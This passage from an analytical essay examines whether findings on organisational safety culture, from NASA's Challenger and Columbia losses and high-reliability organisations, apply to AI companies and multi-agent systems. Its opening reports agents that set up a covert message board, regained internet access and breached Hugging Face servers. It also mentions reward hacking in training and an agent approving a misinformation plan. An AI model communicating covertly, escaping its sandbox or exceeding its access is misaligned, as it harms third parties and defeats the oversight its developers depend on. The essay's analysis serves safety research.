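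By the next day, agents had created a new message board and regained internet access. Between July 11 and July 13, they broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems, where they ran their own code on 41 servers and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI connected the attack to its agents on July 20, after another alarm and about eight weeks after its team first saw an agent using the message board.

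In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI admitted that weaknesses in how it handled and escalated early warnings had contributed to the incident. There is little independent evidence about those decisions. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) drew on access to more than a thousand agent transcripts, but its scope excluded the earlier incidents in training and OpenAI's response.

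### Did OpenAI's staff come to accept the warnings?

Barkett and colleagues cite the incident as evidence that their concern is no longer hypothetical. The June 27 decision supports them most strongly, because staff saw agents breaking their isolation and let the test continue. The July response also resembles NASA's treatment of the O-rings. In *What Happened*, thezvi points out that OpenAI patched the particular flaw but kept training the models that had used the message board.

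However, normalisation of deviance requires people to know about a problem and become more tolerant of it as harmless episodes accumulate, so a bad decision alone is not enough. NASA's engineers had watched the seals erode over several years, whereas the first note on OpenAI's message board appeared less than seven weeks before the June 27 alarm. OpenAI has not published the responders' reasons, so outsiders can't tell whether earlier episodes had reassured the responders or whether they had misjudged something new.

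OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response in early July did not know about the message board or its significance. Its security chief, Dane Stuckey, wrote that "we weren't aware of the agent covert comms at that point", as WIRED reported. WIRED could not establish why employees who knew had apparently not told the leaders. This is structural secrecy, which supports one part of Barkett and colleagues' argument, but the leaders can't have gradually accepted a warning they never received.

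Executives may also have known of a risk and accepted it. According to DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, a syndicated *New York Times* report, two employees had emailed executives months earlier to warn that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to move quickly so the company could release the models on time. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company takes such concerns seriously and has internal channels for them.

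If this account is right, it is better evidence of production pressure than the book and model that Barkett and colleagues cite. But it may describe the kind of deliberate gamble Vaughan ruled out at NASA. It would fit Vaughan's theory only if executives thought the tests were safe because earlier tests had caused no harm.

Other explanations concern the agents. Besides the social pressure discussed earlier, Anderson points to training that may have taught the agents to defer to one another (*Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*). OpenAI also found that it had sometimes rewarded models in training after they exploited their environment in unintended ways (Axios, *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, 2026). These findings help explain why the agents attacked, but not why people let the tests continue.

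Perrow's theory fits the beginning of the incident well. The agents created the first message board using a service and a shared password that OpenAI had given them for another purpose, an interaction that nobody had planned for. But the system was not tightly coupled in the way that a failing reactor is. Staff had weeks to act, and they took the service offline on July 5.

The accident also looks preventable. OpenAI had a system that monitors models' reasoning but was not running it on these tests. The company estimates that the version it now uses would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate may be optimistic, because OpenAI improved its monitoring using what it learned from the investigation. Still, high-reliability theorists could reasonably argue that ordinary precautions would have been enough.

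On the public evidence, poor communication and the misjudgement of June 27 explain the missed warnings better than gradual acceptance does. The responders' notes could change that conclusion. Vaughan's theory would fit well if the responders had dismissed ten earlier breaches because none had caused damage, but not if this was the first breach they had considered. Attorneys general from 15 states have asked OpenAI to preserve evidence, so such records may eventually become public.

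Anthropic and Meta have said that their models, like OpenAI's, hacked real systems during testing. OpenAI's culture is therefore unlikely to be the only cause, although companies that compete for the same customers and staff may share cultural as well as technical weaknesses.

### AI companies as high-reliability organisations

In 2018, the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich argued that when an organisation uses AI for high-risk work, the people and the AI together must function as a high-reliability organisation. This applies to a hospital that uses an AI tool as well as to the company that built it. In 2023, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues wrote about developers. They accepted Perrow's point that accidents in complex systems are hard to avoid, and concluded that companies should focus on keeping small failures from becoming catastrophes. They recommended that developers study near misses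 and encourage staff to question how things are done, but warned that these practices would not be enough.

The same year, Raymond Arnold, who writes about AI safety, made a more practical argument about some companies' plans to use each generation of AI to help make the next one safe. He argued that this works only if someone asks at every step whether the next model is safe to run, and if the company is prepared to stop indefinitely when the answer is no. A pause leaves staff without work, and some may take their knowledge to a less careful competitor. Arnold therefore thinks companies have to make organisational safety one of their top three priorities, not just one of their top seven.

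Arnold also cited a group of hospitals in Iowa that reported a large fall in serious safety events after about eight years of effort, though he was unsure how the hospitals defined these events and whether to believe the figures. If cultural change takes anything like that long, a company has to begin before its models are dangerous.

Chip designers may be a better model for AI companies than aircraft carrier crews. Carrier crews repeat similar operations thousands of times and can learn from small mistakes, whereas an AI company keeps building systems that nobody has operated before. Like AI companies, chip designers create something new under commercial pressure. Because a serious fault can be very expensive, they often employ large teams whose only job is to find faults before production. An AI company could copy this arrangement more easily than it could copy a carrier's culture.

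Kroll and colleagues warned in July 2026 against treating safety culture as a component that a company can add. They drew on the sociologist Susan Silbey, who observed that engineers often think of culture as an operating system to install. Culture can make it acceptable for a junior pilot to overrule a captain, but this will work only if the airline has already decided to accept some unnecessary delays and does not reconsider that decision each time a flight is late.

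One of OpenAI's reforms meets this condition on paper. Staff who receive one of the most serious alerts must now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Anyone who wants to continue has to show that it is safe, which reverses the burden of proof that the *Challenger* engineers faced. OpenAI also paused two weeks of training on models intended for release and kept its largest planned training run on hold, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). These pauses delay OpenAI's own work, and they look more like learning than drift.

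These reforms may not last. NASA also made reforms after *Challenger*, but in 2003 a foam strike led to the loss of the shuttle *Columbia* and another seven astronauts. Foam had struck shuttles on many earlier flights, and managers had come to regard the damage as a maintenance problem. OpenAI's new alerts could encourage the same habit. If 199 out of 200 alerts are false, responders may start to dismiss them without reading them fully.

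A company also needs people who will insist on a pause. In early October, OpenAI dismissed three safety employees, two of whom had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI said they had mishandled sensitive information. The employees disputed this and warned of a chilling effect on their former colleagues, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

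### Measuring safety culture

Much of the public evidence about safety culture at AI companies is testimony. After leaving OpenAI, where he worked on safety transparency for more than three years, David Robinson called its safety culture broken, according to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*. He argued that the company fixes problems only after they emerge, and urged AI developers to bring in experts from nuclear engineering and aviation. His account is valuable, but it can't show whether OpenAI's safety culture is better or worse than its competitors', or whether it has improved.

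The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, grades several companies in its AI Safety Index. Its reviewers rely largely on published documents and companies' answers to a questionnaire. These sources can show whether a company has a policy for pausing dangerous tests, but not whether an on-call engineer would use it.

Response times are a more relevant measure. A company could stage a realistic breach every month without telling on-call staff, then record how long the news takes to reach someone who can stop the test, and whether that person does so. At OpenAI, news of the message board had still not reached the right leaders after almost six weeks. Repeated drills would also directly test the effect of production pressure, because the company could compare responses in ordinary weeks with those in the week before a major release.

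## When findings about human organisations should carry over to AI

Research on NASA's engineers may apply to OpenAI's staff because both are people working to deadlines in large organisations. An AI agent has no job to lose or colleagues to disappoint, so applying the research to agents needs a further argument.

### The argument for transfer

The case for expecting findings to carry over rests on three premises:

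1. Some organisational failures come from divided tasks and unequal information, which do not depend on human psychology.
2. Language models learn from human text and reproduce some human patterns of behaviour.
3. Organisational remedies are cheap to test on AI agents.

When AI agents divide work among themselves, there is reason to expect the failures that divided work causes in human organisations, whatever the agents are like inside. AI systems also learn from human text, which is a reason to expect failures that depend on human psychology. Testing whether a finding carries over takes little effort, so little is lost if it doesn't. Research on people is therefore a good source of ideas, but this argument doesn't show that any particular finding will hold for AI.

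### Divided work and missing information

*Artificial Organisations*, by William Waites of the University of Southampton, compares people's limited attention and memory with the limited amount of text a language model can take in at once. In both cases, the way an organisation divides its work determines what each member can notice.

Human institutions deal with this partly by having people with different information check each other. Waites built a writing system that works the same way. One agent drafts a document, a second compares it with the sources, and a third judges the argument without access to the sources. Over 474 small tasks, the second agent classed 52% of the drafts it reviewed as fabricated. Successful projects took 4.3 rounds on average, and quality scores rose by 79% between the first draft and the accepted one. When Waites gave the system an impossible literature review,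 it went from inventing content to refusing and suggesting alternatives over five rounds.

Waites presents these results as observations, not as a controlled experiment. A single agent might have improved its work as much by revising it four times. All the agents also used models from one family, so they may have missed the same errors.

Shen and colleagues did compare teams with single agents. In their news task, single agents mostly combined a language model with fixed safeguards, such as a filter for sensational headlines, whereas teams almost always used a language model alone. This is an example of the earlier problem, in which goals missing from an agent's assignment disappear from the work. In one run, an agent asked a colleague to approve a plan that maximised misinformation. The colleague had written a more balanced algorithm itself, but it approved the plan.

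One objection is that developers can remove some of these limits. People can't read each other's minds, but a developer can give every agent the same files or a shared memory. A company may therefore do better to share the missing information than to copy a remedy designed for people who couldn't share it. Sharing information will not always be enough, though. In the simulated clinic described earlier, when a team missed a patient, at least one agent usually had all the relevant facts.

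### Human patterns in language models

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, propose that AI assistants behave like people because a model first learns to imitate many characters from text, and later training brings out and refines one of them, the assistant. On this view, a user is dealing with something like a character in a story, and a developer can learn something by asking how a person in the assistant's position would behave.

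*The persona selection model*, a short summary by Anthropic, reports that Claude once told employees it would deliver snacks in person, wearing a blazer and tie. The example shows a limit of comparing Claude to a person, since Claude wrote what a person might write but could not make the delivery. *The persona selection model* leaves open how much of an assistant's behaviour its character explains.

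In *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence*, Wu, Pappu and colleagues (2026) used research on human teams to design 240 tests of teamwork. Each model worked alone, then in a normal team, then in a team with a scripted colleague who caused a problem, such as pushing for an unsafe shortcut. The researchers scored a model only on tasks it could solve alone, so that lack of ability would not be mistaken for poor teamwork.

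All 18 models did worse with a difficult colleague, by 20 to 47 percentage points, so research on people had helped identify real weaknesses. But the models' weaknesses did not always match those of people. People often go along with a group that is clearly wrong, whereas five leading models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic passed 93% to 98% of the tests of unsafe pressure. The same models reached the best deal for their team in only 14% of conflicts. A manager who assumed that agents shared every human weakness would have focused on conformity when the larger problem was resolving conflicts.

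### A test case: decisions in pairs

Even when AI agents and people behave alike, the causes may differ. In *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?*, Okada, Garg and colleagues examined this by giving agents a game that 764 people had already played.

Each player chose one of nine numbered locations, each worth the square of its number in points, from 1 to 81. A predator attacked more often at the higher-numbered locations, and each attack took away 10 points. Players had to learn the risks by experience. After 120 rounds alone, each player had 60 rounds with a partner. Both chose privately, and the game placed them at the midpoint of their choices, where they shared the result. Each then rated their own share of the credit or blame from 0 to 1.

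The 800 agents all ran on Llama-3.3-70B, and brief instructions made each one cautious, neutral or bold. The researchers compared each player's choices alone and with a partner, then looked at how players adjusted from one round to the next. The main results were:

| Measure | People | AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Locations the more cautious partner moved towards the other | 0.34 | 0.67 |
| Locations the bolder partner moved towards the other | 0.54 | 0.36 |
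| Correction in the next round for each location of distance from the partner | 0.37 | 0.08 |
| Response to each step the partner had just taken | 0.15 | 0.02 |
| Credit claimed for successes minus blame accepted for failures | 0.08 | 0.03 |

On average, people moved 0.44 locations towards their partners and agents moved 0.51. Some of this movement could be chance, because a player who seemed unusually cautious when alone would tend to play closer to normal the next time anyway. Someone who saw only the averages would still conclude that agents compromise about as much as people.

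The round-by-round figures suggest a different process. People closed much more of the gap between themselves and their partners than the agents did, and they tended to reciprocate when a partner moved towards them. The agents' response to a partner's last move was too small to distinguish from zero.

Among people, the bolder partner compromised more, whereas among agents the cautious one did. This difference would matter to a company that paired a cautious agent with a bold one to restrain it. In pairs that combined bold and cautious instructions, the average choice rose from 5.2 when the agents played alone to 5.7 when they played together, so pairing made them slightly bolder overall.

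The evidence about responsibility is less clear. Those who gave more weight to their partner's preferences showed less bias in claiming credit and avoiding blame, with a correlation of −0.25 for people and −0.15 for agents. After adjustment for the distance between partners, the figures were −0.13 for people and −0.04 for agents. Only the human figure was statistically significant, but the two did not differ significantly from each other. A separate comparison without that adjustment did find a weaker link in agents.

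Agents also chose exactly 0.5 in 74% of rounds, which left little variation to explain. The results give good reason not to rely on agents' own accounts of their responsibility, but they don't prove that those accounts are unrelated to what agents do.

Okada and colleagues tested only one model, which is much weaker than today's best. The instructions may also have made it less flexible than people. The agents answered without a reasoning step, and a model that reasoned about its partner's last move before answering might respond to it more.

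### No career, no wage and many copies

By default, an AI agent has no pay or career to protect. Kolt adds that damage to its reputation may not deter it, although the company that made it may care a great deal about its own reputation.

Reputation can inform customers and discourage workers from cheating, but only the second effect requires the worker to care about its reputation. *Agents Require Metacognitive and Strategic Reasoning to Succeed* (2025) notes that language models already have reputations, based on benchmark scores and word of mouth. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025) describes a simulated labour market that rates agents on their previous jobs. An employer can use such ratings to avoid unreliable agents, whether or not the agents care about being rated.

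Cheating is harder to discourage when an agent's controller can abandon the agent's identity and return under a new one, a case considered in *Tempting the Agent* (2026). Suppose a good reputation lets an agent charge $10 more per job, and a new identity takes 200 jobs to earn the same trust. Losing the reputation costs $2,000, so the controller has no financial reason to steal $1,500 from a customer. If a new identity takes only 50 jobs, the loss is $500 and the theft is profitable. A marketplace could prevent this by tying each agent to a company or person who can't easily change identity.

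A manager can give a careless employee's work to someone else, but replacing one copy of a model with another achieves nothing if both have the same flaw. But a developer who corrects the model can improve every copy at once, which no training course could do for a workforce.

Instructions can also change an agent far more than they would change a person. In the paired-decision study, agents with the bold instructions averaged location 7.2 when playing alone, while those with the cautious ones averaged 3.1. In a preliminary test, two other sets of instructions told agents to prefer safe options. All 100 agents chose location 1 in every round, even though they were supposed to learn where the risks lay. Findings about lasting human traits, such as personality or attitude to work, are therefore less likely to apply to agents than findings about how to divide a job.

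Researchers can still study incentives without deciding what an agent wants. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) treats an agent's response to incentives as part of a model of its behaviour, without claiming that the agent feels loyalty or wants to keep its position. This answers the objection about motives as long as the response is stable enough to predict what the agent will do next. The evidence is limited because the experiment with language models covered only two models and 60 tasks, with one run in each condition and no real payments. The theory also assumes that an agent can't influence who checks its work.

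### Cheap tests and their limits

Experiments on agents can be cheap. Waites's writing system cost $0.29 per completed project, and Wu and colleagues scored 24,851 runs. The trial of managers' meetings described earlier, by contrast, needed hundreds of teams of employees. A company can also give agents the same task repeatedly, changing one instruction at a time, without the agents tiring or remembering the previous attempt.

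The results may not last, however. *AI Behavioral Science* (2026), a survey of how social scientists can study AI, explains that researchers can infer the goal an AI system behaves as if it were pursuing. But they learn this only for the situations and prompts they tried. Psychologists have a similar difficulty with people, but an AI developer may also replace the model between tests.

Shen and colleagues' results show why a new model needs new tests. With Claude Opus 4.5, the ethics gap between teams and single agents nearly disappeared in the consulting tasks. In the news task, the gap stayed at 0.14 points on a scale from 0 to 1, because the newer model raised the scores of single agents and teams equally, by 0.21 points. A company that tested only single agents would have seen an improvement on the news task but could not have known that teams still scored lower.

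The finding that a safety lead helped the sepsis teams needs the same caution, because Srinivasan and colleagues tested this only on Claude models. The tests are inexpensive enough to repeat, but somebody has to run them on each new model and on the company's own tasks.

### Words borrowed from people

Terms such as "loyalty" and "responsibility" can lead readers to assume human motives. Ibrahim and Cheng (2025), in *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, measured how common human-like descriptions of technology have become. They used a language model to estimate whether "he" or "she" would fit better than "it" in place of a system's name.

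Among the abstracts of 158,847 computer science papers, the share with at least one sentence describing a system in human terms rose from 34% in January 2023 to 40% in December 2024. Among papers about large language models, it rose from just over 40% to 48%. These figures measure wording rather than mistakes, since a researcher can write that a model "decided" something without believing it has a mind.

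Ibrahim and Cheng are more concerned about the assumptions behind the words. They identify five:

- The best ways to train models resemble human methods.
- Models have to reason about human values to be safe and helpful.
- Tests designed for people are suitable for models.
- Human-like behaviour in a model calls for human-like judgements about its intentions.
- Conversations with a model work like conversations between people.

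The assumption about intentions matters most for organisational psychology, because it can lead a company to the wrong remedy. A manager who took So and Imas's word "loyalty" literally might try to weaken an AI adviser's attachment to the CEO. If the manager instead thought the adviser was responding to cues about whose target mattered, they would change its instructions, which worked in So and Imas's experiment.

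Ibrahim and Cheng accept that comparisons with people have been useful, but want researchers to use other approaches as well. Marks and colleagues advise reasoning about AI assistants in human terms, which is compatible with this view as long as researchers use the comparison to find hypotheses. They can then describe the results more plainly. In the paired-decision study, for example, they can write "the agents' choices moved closer together" instead of "the agents compromised", which also suggests a reason.

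### Principles that suit machines

In *Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles*, Xian, Gabison and colleagues take a position between copying human organisations and ignoring them. They think developers should borrow organisational principles but adapt them to what agents can do and how they fail. They compare a profit-making firm with a system of language-model agents:

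| Feature | Firm | Agent system |
|---|---|---|
| Structure | Depends on strategy, size and surroundings | Depends on the task and engineering limits |
| Members | People with limited knowledge and attention | Language-model agents |
| Goals | Managers set them | The user or provider sets them |
| Incentives | Contracts, visibility of tasks, and the balance of risk and reward | A reward function |
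| Oversight | Directors or trustees | The platform's creators, following regulations |
| Growth | Depends on industry, structure and technology | Depends on structure, interactions and resources |

A developer can't simply recreate a company's organisation chart with AI agents, because agents differ from employees. They have no human experience behind their roles, and they may not play those roles consistently through a long conversation. They can also explore many options in parallel while sharing one long-term memory, which employees can't do.

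Xian and colleagues propose a simple test. An organisational principle H is useful if it gives better average performance over a set of tasks than the existing principle, H₀:

average performance with H > average performance with H₀

Whether dividing work among AI agents improves performance depends on how a company measures it. Shen and colleagues' teams of agents did better than single agents on business goals but worse on ethics.

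The analysis leads to three broad recommendations. Developers should balance the abilities of different agents so that the whole system makes consistent decisions. Before adding agents, they should weigh the expected gain against the resources needed to monitor them. They should also combine internal controls, such as roles and mutual criticism, with external ones, such as retraining and limits on internet access.

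Xian and colleagues give more specific advice, adapting the habits of high-reliability organisations to agents that write software. To encourage a preoccupation with failure, a developer would give the largest reward when the whole program runs successfully, and little or none for individual steps. To discourage agents from oversimplifying, the system would accept a change only after running the code. Several agents would examine the critical parts.

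These proposals are untested and could go wrong. A program for diagnosing sepsis can run perfectly and still miss half the patients who have it, so rewarding a program for running would not be enough. Adding reviewers also did not reliably help the sepsis teams. Xian and colleagues are right that principles need adapting, but a principle that fits machines will not necessarily make them safer.

Business projects offer a more practical reason to carry findings over to AI. Companies have long delegated work to people who misunderstand instructions, privately disagree with them or behave better during probation than afterwards. They cope partly by separating roles. On a software project, one person decides what the product should do, another manages the schedule, analysts write the requirements, developers build the parts and testers try to break them. Most developers do narrow work that others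 could take over, in small steps that a colleague can inspect and reverse.

AI agents could work under the same limits even when they are capable of more, while people kept the roles that carry accountability. One advantage is that a company can undo a small change more easily than a large one. But Shen and colleagues saw ethical concerns disappear in narrow jobs. Copying how businesses divide work therefore succeeds only if the company includes the product owner and testers, who look at the whole product, as well as the developers' narrow jobs.

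### Psychology, competition and law

Psychology applies when the subjects are people, but it may not explain what matters most. A safety review may be rushed because a rival has released a product, investors want a quick return or the law doesn't require the review. A psychologist would naturally examine the reviewers and their team, and could miss these causes. *AI Behavioral Science* notes that the profit-making companies that design many AI systems don't currently bear the costs their products impose on others. Training staff to speak up wouldn't change that, and might let a company blame its staff for a problem its owners created.

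New York's hiring law supports this objection. Employers could decide for themselves that the law did not cover them, so improving auditors' judgement would have made little difference. Groupthink is an especially tempting explanation, despite the doubts described earlier.

Competition and law affect safety through the decisions people make, and teams under the same pressure can decide differently. Suppose reviewers miss 20% of serious faults in ordinary weeks and 40% in the week before a rival's launch. The company then changes how it runs reviews, and the figures fall to 10% and 20%. The way the team works matters, because the change halved the share of faults missed in both kinds of week. Competition still has an effect, since reviewers miss twice the share of faults before a launch that they do in an ordinary week.

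An experiment inside one company can measure the effect of new reviews but not of ownership or laws, because all its teams have the same owners and face the same laws. To measure the effect of rules, researchers have to compare people working under different rules, as the Gujarat experiment did with its two systems for paying and checking auditors.
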